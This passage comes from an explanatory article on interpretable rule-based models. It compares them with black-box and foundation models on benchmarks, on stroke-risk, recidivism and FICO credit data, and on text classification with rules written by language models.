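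Some of the 35 rules are odd. "Capital gain is very high" gives −3.94 points, a strong push towards the higher income, as expected, but "capital gain is high" gives +3.42, an almost equally strong push towards the lower income. Another rule applies only to people from Scotland with little education and fairly high capital gains. These last two rules look like patterns learned from a handful of people. A user could spot and question them much more easily here than in a boosted model with hundreds of trees.

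The small version of FLARE averages 33 rules with 1.4 conditions each. Its macro-F1 of 74.0 is 8 points above that of CORELS and about the same as that of logistic regression. A single model gains little from more rules, scoring 74.9 with 67 rules and 75.1 with 163. To raise the score further, the researchers train eight models on different parts of the training data and merge them into one large set of rules. The merged set has 269 different rules, about eight times as many as the small version, and scores 77.2, or 77.7 after tuning.

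Large FLARE came within 1.1 points of CatBoost on CC18, but on TabArena CatBoost had lower error than FLARE on all 38 tasks, and an EBM did on 37. FLARE and the random forest each beat the other on 19 tasks. If that forest is the default one that anchors the Elo scale, FLARE would rate somewhere near 1,000, more than 900 points below the leading foundation models. An EBM is therefore a better first choice for someone willing to accept a sum of 269 rules, since it is also a sum of small effects and the user can read each one from a curve. The researchers have not tested whether people understand FLARE's rules, or whether training with a different random seed produces the same rules.

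### Which part of a rule learner matters most

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez designed FLARE after testing the rules and weights of four published learners separately. Among them, RL-Net learns an ordered list, DR-Net a rule set and GradTree a decision tree. They first ran each learner with its default settings, then kept its rules and fitted new weights with logistic regression. In a third run, they replaced the rules with random ones of the same size and fitted weights to those. The figures are macro-F1 scores on CC18.

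| Learner | As published | Own rules, new weights | Random rules, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 67.0 | 71.3 | 66.3 |
| RL-Net | 63.5 | 66.6 | 52.5 |
| GradTree | 60.8 | 61.5 | 51.8 |
| DR-Net | 57.9 | 59.5 | 51.2 |

Refitting the weights improved all four learners, though DR-Net's gain could be due to chance. As a control with no rule search, the researchers grew 30 completely random trees, treated their leaves as rules, and fitted only the weights. Surprisingly, this scored 72.2, higher than any of the four learners, even with their weights refitted. The researchers conclude that performance depends mainly on how the rules are weighted.

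Their table supports the more limited conclusion that finding good rules matters a lot when there are few of them. New weights added 0.8 to 4.4 points, while replacing a learner's own rules with random ones of the same size lowered the score by 5 to 14. The random trees didn't need a search because they had up to 960 leaves, and with that many rules some are bound to be useful. In FLARE too, searching for conditions added 2.4 points to a single model of 100 rules but only 0.9 when eight such models were merged.

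The number of rules behind each prediction also matters. When the researchers counted only the ten largest contributions, FLARE lost about one point, mostly on datasets with more than two labels. When they counted only the five largest, it lost 3.2 points. They also tried limiting each rule to contributing to one label. Macro-F1 fell by between 5 and 28 points on the three datasets with several labels where they tested this, but did not change on a dataset with two labels. An ordinary rule list uses a single rule for each prediction, and in CORELS that rule supports a single label. The weakness of CORELS on these benchmarks therefore probably comes in large part from the form of the model, which a better search cannot fix.

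Most of FLARE's accuracy comes from simple rules. Of the 120 rules in each of its eight models, 100 have a single condition. Adding 20 rules with up to two conditions raised a single model's score by only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. Where the researchers could list every possible one-condition rule, doing so scored 0.6 points higher than searching for the best 100. On many tables, then, a model can get most of its accuracy by adding up the separate effects of single features. A rule list is poorly suited to this because it needs a separate rule for each combination of features that leads to a different risk.

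### Whether noisy data leave anything to gain

Rudin and her colleagues argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) that the gap should be small on many of the problems where transparency matters. They start from the fact that outcomes such as rearrest or illness depend partly on chance. No model can predict that part, and a flexible model is more likely to mistake it for a pattern.

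Label noise makes a model's measured error less reliable. If a model is wrong on a share *L* of cases and a random share ρ of the labels flips, its measured error *e* becomes *L* + ρ(1 − 2*L*). With *L* = 10% and ρ = 20%, *e* rises from 10% to 26%, and the variance of the error on a single case, *e*(1 − *e*), rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

Second, higher variance allows a larger difference between training error and true error. Let *R* be the number of models whose true error is close to the best, σ² the largest variance among them, and *n* the number of training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these models satisfies

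true error − training error ≤ (2/3*n*) ln(*R*/δ) + √((2σ²/*n*) ln(*R*/δ))

With a million such models, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 6.6 percentage points at the lower variance and 9.2 at the higher one.

Third, the analyst notices in cross-validation that the model does worse on new data, and switches to a simpler class of models. In an experiment on four real datasets, Semenova and colleagues added label noise and let cross-validation choose the depth of a CART tree. The chosen depth fell as the noise increased.

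Fourth, in a simpler class, a larger share of the models performs nearly as well as the best one. Semenova and colleagues call this share the Rashomon ratio. They found the effect on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. By Rudin's earlier argument, a larger share makes it more likely that one of the good models is simpler still. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) stresses that this applies even when a complicated process produced the data, because the analyst still has to simplify to avoid fitting the noise.

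The argument is a sound warning against needless flexibility, but it doesn't determine how simple the best model will be. A tree of depth six is simpler than one of depth twelve and still has up to 64 leaves. Averaging many models, as random forests do, also reduces variance, and it was the largest single improvement to FLARE, at 2.4 points. A tabular foundation model has a further advantage because it uses what it learned from other tables and doesn't have to fit millions of weights to 1,000 noisy rows.

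Some benchmark results do fit the argument. In the formula, more examples offset more noise, so the extra allowance for noise shrinks from 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 examples to about 0.25 with 100,000. Simple models should therefore compete best on small datasets. Among the 20 methods that Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez ranked, logistic regression had an average rank of 5.7 on datasets with up to 1,000 rows and worse than 8.8 on larger ones. On TabArena, where the datasets come from real applications, logistic regression's AUC was only 0.033 below CatBoost's.

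That is evidence for simple models in general, but much weaker evidence for rule lists. NeuRules, the only ordered list in the table above that outputs probabilities, was 0.11 behind CatBoost on the same tasks. Extra complexity also continued to improve results beyond the level of boosted trees. If noise left almost nothing more to learn on most tables, the foundation models could hardly have won so consistently or cut the average error so much.

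These averages can hide datasets on which every method does equally well. Angelino and colleagues report that CORELS matched random forests on the arrest and police data, which are noisy and have few features. This is compatible with an average gap of 12 points between the same two methods on CC18, which includes tic-tac-toe and other board games whose outcomes follow from exact rules. Cheng and colleagues warn that TabAbax may do worse on data with a weak signal, because they removed unpredictable tables from its training data.

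Neither benchmark breaks down its results by the amount of noise in each dataset, so the argument has not been tested directly at this scale. A user can test it on a single dataset by training a rule list, boosted trees and a foundation model on the same splits. If all three make about the same number of errors, the remaining errors probably come from noise or from information that the table doesn't contain. If the foundation model is clearly more accurate, the rule list is missing a real pattern, and the cases that only the foundation model gets right may show which condition or feature to add.

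## Deciding whether the gap matters: stroke, recidivism and credit

A hospital, a court or a bank can't use a benchmark average to decide whether to accept a transparent model, because each has its own data and its errors have different consequences. Researchers have compared transparent models with black boxes on real decisions in all three fields, and mostly found smaller gaps than the benchmark averages suggest.

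### Stroke risk in atrial fibrillation

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that makes blood clots, and therefore strokes, more likely. Doctors use point scores to help decide who should take anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots. The CHADS2 score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A later version, CHA2DS2-VASc, also counts vascular disease, ages 65 to 74 and female sex.

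Letham and colleagues wanted a more accurate replacement that was just as easy to read. They used insurance claims from Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes, and took every patient with a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and a year of records on either side of it. Of these 12,586 patients, 1,786 (14%) had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. One of the five cross-validation folds produced this list:

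| Line | Patient | Stroke risk within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% (53.8–63.8%) |
| 2 | Otherwise, cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% (44.8–50.7%) |
| 3 | Otherwise, mini-stroke | 23.8% (19.5–28.4%) |
| 4 | Otherwise, blocked or narrowed carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% (12.2–19.6%) |
| 5 | Otherwise, altered state of consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% (12.2–20.2%) |
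| 6 | Otherwise, aged 70 or under | 4.6% (3.9–5.4%) |
| 7 | Otherwise (default) | 8.7% (7.9–9.6%) |

The top three lines mostly pick out people who have already had a stroke or mini-stroke, in order of severity. The lower lines include age and vascular disease, which doctors already knew were risk factors.

| Model | AUC, all patients | AUC, men only |
|---|---|---|
| Average over many rule lists | 0.775 | 0.778 |
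| Random forest | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.739 |
| Single rule list | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 | 0.753 |
| CHADS2 | 0.721 | 0.730 |
| CART | 0.704 | 0.581 |
| C5.0 | 0.704 | 0.539 |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | 0.677 | 0.701 |

The single list clearly beat both point scores and both trees, and it came within 0.018 of the random forest. Among the 4,218 men, though, its lead over CHADS2 shrank to 0.008 and the forest's lead over it grew to 0.035. Logistic regression also scored slightly higher than the list and took about three seconds to train. Letham and colleagues don't count it as interpretable, but a regression with only a few features would be about as readable as a point score.

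The comparison included no neural network. It also favoured the list over the point scores, because the list learned from the same Medicaid population that supplied the test patients, while the scores came from elsewhere. A test on other patients would show how much of the lead was real. Eleven years later, nobody appears to have published one, or to have reported using the list in a clinic. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, still recommend Bayesian Rule Lists to clinical researchers who want readable rules. But Simon, Kraiński and colleagues (2025) note in *Secondary Prevention of AFAIS* that guidelines still base anticoagulation on CHA2DS2-VASc, which came last in the table above.

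Researchers have since trained neural networks for the same task. Hsu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Independent Recurrent Networks for Forecasting Stroke in Atrial Fibrillation*, trained one on 40 measurements tracked over the two years before a patient's first episode. The network processes the history of each measurement separately, so a doctor can see how much each one adds to the predicted risk. Yu, Azariah and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of clinical data with scanned ECGs using deep learning methods*, combined clinical data with scans of paper electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). The review *Machine Learning and Arrhythmia* describes a third network, which Jung and colleagues built from Korean insurance records.

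AUCs from different groups of patients aren't comparable, but all these studies also tested CHA2DS2-VASc, which gives a rough common yardstick.

| Model | AUC | CHA2DS2-VASc, same study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list (Letham and colleagues) | 0.756 | 0.677 | 0.079 |
| Network on Korean insurance records | 0.727 | 0.651 | 0.076 |
| Network on two-year histories (Hsu and colleagues) | 0.764 | 0.650 | 0.114 |
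| Network with electrocardiograms (Yu and colleagues) | 0.816 | 0.666 | 0.150 |

The two largest gains are also fragile. At a second hospital, the AUC of Hsu and colleagues' network fell from 0.764 to 0.646. An ordinary recurrent network, which processes all the measurements together, reached an AUC of only 0.633 at the first hospital, lower than the point score's. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent, since the network's reported hit rate and precision imply that about 4% of the test patients had a stroke, while the table of patients gives 8.8%.

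After discarding many scans for poor quality, Yu and colleagues had only 631 patients, 25 of whom had a stroke. Logistic regression on the clinical data alone reached 0.766, which is within their network's 95% interval of 0.704 to 0.914. The published rates correspond to only ten strokes in the test group. At the chosen cut-off, the network detected three of them with one false alarm, while a random forest without the scans detected four with two false alarms.

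Goh and Bhaskar (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Stroke Prognosis and Prediction*, pooled earlier studies of this task and found an AUC of 0.68 for machine learning overall and an average of 0.67 for neural networks. They concluded that such models weren't yet good enough for widespread clinical use. The newer results suggest that networks gain most when they can use data a rule list can't, such as an image or a long series of blood tests. Nobody has yet shown that a network would beat the list by much on a plain record of diagnoses and drugs.

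### Rearrest in Broward County

COMPAS, the proprietary score that Rudin criticised, rates defendants from 1 to 10. Angelino and colleagues followed ProPublica in treating 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest. On the 6,907 people with complete records, COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, and the CORELS rule lists, which use only age, sex and prior offences, were right 66.5% of the time. Both figures varied by nearly two percentage points between folds, so the half-point difference doesn't show that CORELS is more accurate. A two-rule list that used only age and prior offences did about as well.

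Dressel and Farid (2018) later matched COMPAS's accuracy of about 65% with a logistic regression on two features, and found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice did as well as COMPAS. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) summarises their results alongside newer work in which simple models matched black boxes on data from Florida and Kentucky. The models in that work did not transfer well between places, so each court system would have to retrain its own.

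The random forests and other black boxes that CORELS matched on these data ran with default settings and were given the same true-or-false features as the rule learners, so none could use a person's exact age. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) reports a less restricted comparison, which found small but consistent gaps. For any new offence within two years, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.745, a random forest 0.753 and boosted trees 0.759. The gap was wider for drug offences within six months, where logistic regression had an AUC of 0.782 and boosted trees 0.811.

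Criminologists disagreed about whether complex methods predicted recidivism better than simple ones before anyone tested CORELS. In 2013, Berk and Bleich argued that complex methods were substantially more accurate, while Tollenaar and van der Heijden found no real advantage over logistic regression on well-prepared data. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) mostly supported the second view, finding many methods equally accurate across a wide range of recidivism problems.

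#### Problems with the data

The Broward data are a weak basis for judging whether the gap matters. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's two-year dataset left out people without a new arrest if they had less than two years of follow-up, but kept people with a new arrest regardless. This error raised the apparent rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%. In Angelino and colleagues' version of the data, the rate is 46%, so predicting "no" for everyone is right 54% of the time, and the list's 66.5% accuracy looks like a useful improvement. At a rate of 36%, the same prediction would be right 64% of the time. The list's accuracy would also change on corrected data, so the new margin can't be calculated from the published figures.

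*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that, according to COMPAS's developer, the dataset also lacks several of the risk factors COMPAS uses. The comparison therefore shows that the extra questions didn't help COMPAS, but not that they are useless. A better model with all the answers might get past 66%.

Another objection is that courts care about new crimes, but the label in these data records only new charges, which also depend on where the police look and whom they look for. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) describes this criticism, made by Bao and colleagues, and accepts that the data contain no reliable ground truth. Researchers still use the data as a benchmark, and *tensorFM* (2026) again found simple models competitive there. Agreement between methods on a flawed label is poor evidence that they would agree on the real outcome.

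#### The limit on prediction

For rare crimes, no available model gives a court much certainty. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) works this out for COMPAS and violent reoffending. A score's *likelihood ratio* is the share of reoffenders it flags divided by the share of other people it flags, which is 4.3 here. The odds that a flagged person will reoffend are then

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × 4.3

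| Share who would commit a violent offence | Chance for a flagged person | People detained per offence prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 12.5 |
| 3% | 12% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 18% | 5.5 |
| 17.3% (Broward data) | 47% | 2.1 |

The lower rates are typical for defendants awaiting trial. At 3%, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 32 for a flagged person to be more likely than not to commit a violent offence. The same calculation applies to a rule list, so replacing COMPAS with a readable model would not solve this problem.

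#### Fairness

A readable model also doesn't remove the racial differences that made COMPAS notorious. Among people who weren't rearrested, both COMPAS and CORELS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. For violent offences, COMPAS wrongly flagged 14.2% of Black defendants and 4.9% of white defendants. The CORELS rules never used race, even when Angelino and colleagues included it as a feature. But they did use age and previous crimes, and Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had 4.4 previous crimes on record, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

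Angelino and colleagues argue that people can debate the fairness of their lists more easily because everyone can see that they rely on age and criminal history, but they don't claim that the lists are fair. A court could then ask whether heavier policing had inflated those histories. They also warn against using the lists to set policy, since the rules describe who was rearrested and not what detention or release would cause.

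A study from Catalonia also supports the case against black boxes. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) compared RisCanvi, a risk tool used in Catalan prisons, with a simple point system and with CatBoost, a form of boosted trees. The point system and CatBoost both reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy rates for people who reoffend and people who don't) of about 70%. Both also cut RisCanvi's rate of missed reoffenders by more than 65%. RisCanvi had looked about as accurate as the others only because it mostly predicted the more common outcome. The improvement came from retraining on local outcomes, and CatBoost's complexity added almost nothing.

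### Credit: the FICO challenge

In 2018, FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with Google and several universities. It released anonymised records of 10,459 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit secured on their homes. Each record had 23 features from a credit report, such as the number of accounts in good standing and the share of available credit in use. Entrants had to predict whether each applicant would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and 52% did.

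FICO asked entrants to build a black box and explain it, but two of the teams it honoured submitted transparent models instead. The winners, from IBM Research, used a small unordered rule set. Their algorithm chooses the best combination from a small pool of candidate rules, searches for a missing rule that would improve the result, adds it to the pool and repeats, rather than mining all the candidates beforehand. Their published example has two rules for approving an applicant. Both use an outside credit score, the number of satisfactory accounts and the share of credit in use, and applicants with fewer satisfactory accounts need a higher score.

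A team at Duke University that included Rudin won a separate recognition award. Its model sorts the features into ten groups, such as late payments, computes a risk score for each group, and combines the ten scores into an overall risk. It is a sum of readable parts, like the explainable boosting machines in the benchmarks, rather than a rule list.

The methods differed little in accuracy. The IBM team's rule sets classified about 72% of held-out applicants correctly, and a random forest about 73%. The Duke team found its model as accurate as the neural networks it trained. Most published models of any type score between 70% and 74% on these data. The data have since become a common test for transparent models, but the sample is unusual because few lenders would see half their customers fall so far behind. These figures therefore don't apply directly to a normal loan book.

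Because so little accuracy is at stake, the duty to explain a refusal carries more weight. Regulation B requires American lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision. Those reasons must be factors the lender actually used, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The rule doesn't forbid black boxes, but a lender that uses one has to show that its after-the-fact explanations name the real factors. If those explanations misdescribe the model, as Rudin warns they can, the lender faces a legal risk.

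Rules don't always yield good reasons for a denial either. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 20 satisfactory accounts and a score of at least 70, or anyone with a score of at least 76. An applicant with 12 accounts and a score of 74 fails both rules. The lender could cite the number of accounts or the score, and either reason would be true. An ordered list has a similar problem when an applicant reaches the default rule, because the only literal reason is that no earlier rule applied. The Duke model makes reasons easier to give, since the lender can name the groups of features that added most to the applicant's risk.

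The outside credit score is a more basic weakness. FICO supplied only the final number, so even a two-rule model that depends on it contains a small black box. A refused applicant would learn that the score was too low, but not why.

In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice similarly ruled that people have a right to ask how an automated credit assessment actually used their data, and that giving them a complex formula doesn't satisfy this right. Publishing a long rule list might also be insufficient if an ordinary applicant couldn't follow it.

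### Transparent scores that fell short

Transparent models aren't always accurate enough. In *Feasibility and evaluation of a large-scale external validation approach for patient-level prediction*, Reps, Williams and colleagues (2020) tested five published stroke formulas, including CHADS2 and CHA2DS2-VASc, on records from the United States and South Korea. The patients were women with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation who had never had a stroke or taken an anticoagulant. Among those aged 65 and over, the formulas' average AUCs across the larger databases ranged from 0.55 to 0.61. In a later version of the Medicaid database used to build the rule list, which had 25,880 such women, the AUCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.57. Reps and colleagues concluded that the existing models did not perform well for older women and suggested trying more complex methods.

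CHADS2 had an AUC of 0.54 there, compared with 0.717 among the women in Letham and colleagues' study. The two groups differ in several ways, but much of the drop probably comes from excluding people with an earlier stroke. An earlier stroke is the strongest predictor, and without those people, two of the six CHADS2 points add almost no information.

The same change would reduce the rule list's performance. Its first two lines, which have by far the highest risks, would hardly apply to these women, and the last four lines only separate risks of about 5% from those of about 16%. Doctors already know that a previous stroke means high risk. The list's AUC of 0.756 therefore probably overstates its value for the patients whose treatment is in doubt.

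This is a strong case against using an old score on new patients, but a weaker one against transparency, because Reps and colleagues tested no black box and the American data lacked many of the inputs for one of the formulas. Refitting a transparent model can help. *Machine Learning and Arrhythmia* cites a study by Joddrell and colleagues in which CHA2DS2-VASc reached only 0.535 for strokes within three years, while linear discriminant analysis, a weighted sum of features, reached 0.654. That is still poor, but a hospital in this position should try a new list or regression before concluding that it needs a network.

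### Turning a gap into decisions per thousand people

A difference in accuracy converts directly into a number of extra errors. Of 1,000 defendants like those in Broward County, CORELS would misclassify 335 and COMPAS 340. With 6,907 people in the data, each figure has a standard error of about six, so the difference of five could easily be due to chance.

For AUC, the conversion takes one more step. AUC is also the share of true cases that a model catches, averaged over all possible false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. The average number of extra cases caught, for the same number of false alarms, is therefore

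extra cases per 1,000 people = 1,000 × share who have the outcome × difference in AUC

In the Medicaid data, 142 patients per 1,000 had a stroke. The random forest's AUC is 0.018 higher than the rule list's, and 142 × 0.018 is about 2.6.

| Change of model | Difference in AUC | Extra strokes caught per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| From CHA2DS2-VASc to the rule list | 0.079 | 11.2 |
| From CHADS2 to the rule list | 0.035 | 5.0 |
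| From the rule list to logistic regression | 0.011 | 1.6 |
| From the rule list to the random forest | 0.018 | 2.6 |

Catching a stroke here means flagging the patient before it happens. If treatment prevented half of the flagged strokes, between one and two more people per 1,000 would avoid a stroke with the forest than with the list.

These averages include cut-offs that no hospital would choose, such as flagging 95% of healthy patients. A real decision uses one cut-off, and the list offers only a few. The widths of its credible intervals give a rough idea of how many patients each line captured, because a line with risk *p* and standard error *s* must cover about *p*(1 − *p*)/*s*² people. For the first line, that is 0.589 × 0.411 / 0.0255², or about 370. Adding up all seven lines gives about 9,700 patients, close to the 10,069 in a training set. Scaled to 1,000 patients, of whom about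 148 have a stroke in this reconstruction, the choices look like this:

| Flag patients on | Patients flagged | Strokes among them |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 38 | 22 |
| Lines 1 and 2 | 151 | 77 |
| Lines 1 to 3 | 187 | 85 |
| Lines 1 to 5 | 259 | 97 |
| All except line 6 | 692 | 134 |

Using the list, a hospital that could treat 400 patients per 1,000 would have to either stop at 259 or pick the other 141 at random from the 433 people on the default line. A forest or a regression gives nearly every patient a different risk, so the hospital could set its cut-off anywhere. The list's disadvantage will therefore be larger than average at some cut-offs and may almost disappear at the steps in the table.

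The cost of each kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. On the FICO data, a rule set that is one percentage point less accurate than a forest makes ten more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants. For a lender that earns $2,000 on a good loan and loses $20,000 on a bad one, those ten errors cost $20,000 if they are good customers refused and $200,000 if they are bad loans approved. Overall accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, so a lender should compare models at the cut-off that suits its own costs.

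A change of setting can reduce accuracy by more than any of these gaps. The AUC of Hsu and colleagues' network fell by 0.118 at the second hospital. At the Medicaid stroke rate, that loss would mean about 17 fewer strokes caught per 1,000 patients, more than six times the gap between the rule list and the random forest. The rule list might lose as much at a new hospital, so the only safe way to compare the models is to test them on that hospital's own patients.

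## Using rules on text

The stroke, rearrest and credit models used tables whose columns already had a meaning. A doctor's note or a film review has no columns, so the analyst has to create the conditions before running a rule learner. The simplest method is to create one condition per word, such as "the review contains 'boring'".

### Why words make poor conditions

Mining rules from text is difficult because there are too many words and most of them are rare. In a test on patient notes, *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) kept only words that appeared in at least five training notes, but still allowed up to 5,000 of them. Those 5,000 words make about 12.5 million pairs. A minimum support of 10%, which suited the stroke records, would keep "the" and "patient" but remove most of the words that distinguish one note from another.

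Synonyms make this worse. Suppose "great", "excellent", "superb" and "wonderful" each appear in 4% of reviews, independently of one another. All four fall below a 5% minimum support, although about 15% of reviews contain at least one of them. Antecedents can't use "or", so the list would need four rules to cover one idea, and each rule would add to the length penalty.

Word conditions also ignore order, and with it negation. These three reviews contain the same words, each the same number of times:

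- "The plot was good and the acting was not bad." (positive)
- "The acting was good and the plot was not bad." (positive)
- "The plot was bad and the acting was not good." (negative)

Any rule over single words gives all three reviews the same label, so it gets at least one wrong. Examples with identical features but different outcomes also limited the lists on the arrest data, but those outcomes were uncertain, whereas anyone who reads these reviews can tell them apart. Conditions on pairs of neighbouring words would separate "not bad" from "not good", but a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 25 million ordered pairs, and "not at all bad" contains neither "not bad" nor "not good".

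Rules over words also lose numeric values. Kumar and colleagues point out that such a rule can test whether a note mentions creatinine, a blood measurement, but cannot test its value.

### What rules over words have achieved

William Cohen, who designed RIPPER, developed a successor called SLIPPER with Yoram Singer in 1999. It uses a similar search but lets its rules vote. If a rule covers a share *p* of the total weight in positive examples and *q* in negative ones, its vote is

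α = ½ ln((*p* + ε)/(*q* + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant. A rule with *p* = 20% and *q* = 2% gets a vote of about 1.15. SLIPPER then multiplies the weight of the covered positives by 0.32 and that of the covered negatives by 3.2, which leaves about 6.3% on each side, so the next search concentrates on examples that the rule doesn't explain. It classifies a text by adding up the votes of the rules that apply, much as FLARE does.

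Kumar and colleagues, including Cohen, tested SLIPPER on five text datasets with up to 750 training examples. With all 750, it misclassified 3.7% of text messages in a spam test. On single sentences from Amazon, Yelp and IMDb reviews, it got between 29% and 35% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. On YouTube spam, its error rose from 23% with 100 examples to 34% with 750. A tree learner that used word weights got 6.6% wrong on the same dataset, so the failure probably comes from SLIPPER rather than from the words.

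In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare scorecards with neural networks. They fine-tuned a small language model (0.8 billion weights) separately for each of nine tasks and fitted 16-word scorecards to imitate it. They report how often each scorecard agreed with the network, not how often it was right. But a scorecard can be right only where it agrees with the network or the network is wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed the agreement rate plus the network's error rate.

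| Task | Network's accuracy | Upper limit for the 16-word scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of voice command | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Spam in text messages | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Seven kinds of voice command | 98.2% | 83.5% |
| Formal or informal | 94.8% | 83.9% |
| Sarcasm | 88.8% | 77.5% |
| Toxic comments | 85.5% | 75.5% |
| IMDb film reviews | 94.5% | 75.3% |
| Sentiment | 90.5% | 71.8% |

A scorecard of words comes close to the network on tasks where a few words identify the class, such as detecting spam or recognizing simple commands. It falls far behind on sentiment and sarcasm, where the reader has to combine words or infer what the writer meant. Doubling the scorecard from 16 to 32 words helped only slightly, raising its average agreement with the network from 73% to 75% on five of the tasks.

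Tsetlin machines, which Granmo introduced in 2018, use far more rules. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (2026) describes the usual design. Each rule, called a clause, requires some words to be present and others to be absent. Half of a class's clauses vote for the class and half against it, and the machine predicts the class with the highest net vote. A clause such as "contains 'good' and doesn't contain 'not'" handles simple negation, but it still can't separate the three reviews above.

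*Using the Tsetlin Machine to Learn Human-Interpretable Rules for High-Accuracy Text Categorization* (2018) reports that the Tsetlin machine matched or beat every other method tested on newsgroup topics and IMDb reviews. *Drop Clause* (2021) compares a later version with BERT, a neural language model from 2018. Rules over words again worked best on topics, and the Tsetlin machine was more accurate than BERT on two collections of Reuters news. It was close behind on film reviews, but less accurate at sorting questions into six types.

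Researchers have since added knowledge from pretrained networks. *Enhancing Interpretable Clauses Semantically using Pretrained Word Representation* (2021) adds related words to each text to address synonyms. *Clusters are All You Need* (2026) pretrains the machine on groups of words taken from BERT and typically comes within one or two percentage points of BERT-large. However, this result depends on 2,000 clauses, and although a person can read any one of them, they can't follow 2,000 votes. BERT is also a poor proxy for the language models of 2026.

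### Letting a language model write the rules

A language model can also help learn the rules without taking part in the predictions. CLIPPER, introduced by Kumar and colleagues, keeps SLIPPER's voting and reweighting but replaces its search with a language model. In each round, the model takes up to 100 labelled examples and writes one rule as a short program. CLIPPER scores the rule on all the training data, then keeps or rejects it. The rules can use *regular expressions*, which are patterns for matching text, to account for word order and numbers.

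With 750 examples, CLIPPER's average error on the five text datasets was 14.8%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER. When CLIPPER's rules could test only for single words, its error rose only to 16.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing better words, probably because the language model has already learned which ones express approval or appear in spam.

The model's training data may also have included these old datasets. On economics abstracts whose labels appeared after its training ended, the lead over SLIPPER shrank to 1.5 points (6.9% error versus 8.4%). This doesn't prove that the earlier lead came from memorization, because the new task was to find papers that use machine learning, and keywords identify that topic well.

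A CLIPPER training run on a table of 250 examples cost about $0.04, and CLIPPER makes predictions without a language model. After training on 200 examples, it sorted bank customers' questions into five types with at most six rules per type and got 8.0% wrong. RuleChef, another system in which a language model writes the rules, got 39.7% wrong.

Long documents remain difficult. Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict which of 55 medical calculators a patient note required. With the most training data, CLIPPER was correct on 28.5% of the notes and SLIPPER on 30.9%, so access to the full text gave CLIPPER no advantage. Neither method was given the question that the calculator was meant to answer, which made the task harder.

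CLIPPER did much better at extracting specific values from the same kind of note, where doctors use standard phrases. A pattern such as a number followed by "-year-old" finds a patient's age. Across ten kinds of value, including sodium, weight and heart rate, about 96% of the values the rules returned were correct, and the rules found 91% of those requested. A rule list could then use these values as ordinary numeric features.

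### Asking questions first, then applying rules

For each prediction, the two-stage method uses a language model only to answer specific questions about the text. A transparent model then classifies the text from the answers. For the three reviews above, the questions might be "Does the reviewer praise the plot?" and "Does the reviewer praise the acting?" Both answers are yes for the first two reviews and no for the third, so a list with one rule classifies all three correctly.

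An expert or the language model itself can write the questions. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten yes-or-no questions and answer them for each text, then fitted a logistic regression to the answers. Haiku repeatedly replaced weak questions based on which classes the regression confused.

Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, put the questions in a decision tree instead. Their algorithm builds each split as follows:

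1. Start with "Does it belong to the positive class?", without telling the language model what the classes are.
2. Have the model answer for every training text, which gives a "yes" group and a "no" group.
3. Show the model texts that ended up in the right and wrong groups, and have it rewrite the question.
4. After 10 or 20 rewrites, keep the question that gave the purest groups, and repeat the process in each branch.

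The table gives test accuracy. The first three rows come from Butler and colleagues. The other five come from Grari and colleagues, who averaged over four small language models from 2025.

| Task | Two-stage model | Prompted language model | Model over words |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 81.3% | 89.7% | 80.0% |
| Seven emotions | 41.0% | 38.7% | 31.3% |
| Credit risk (FICO data) | 69.0% | 50.7% | 62.3% |
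| Tuberculosis | 72.8% | 65.1% | 80.2% |
| Spam | 99.0% | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Attempts to bypass safety rules | 93.4% | 91.4% | 96.8% |
| Bank customers leaving | 65.2% | 54.1% | 63.2% |
| IMDb film reviews | 95.1% | 95.2% | 75.2% |

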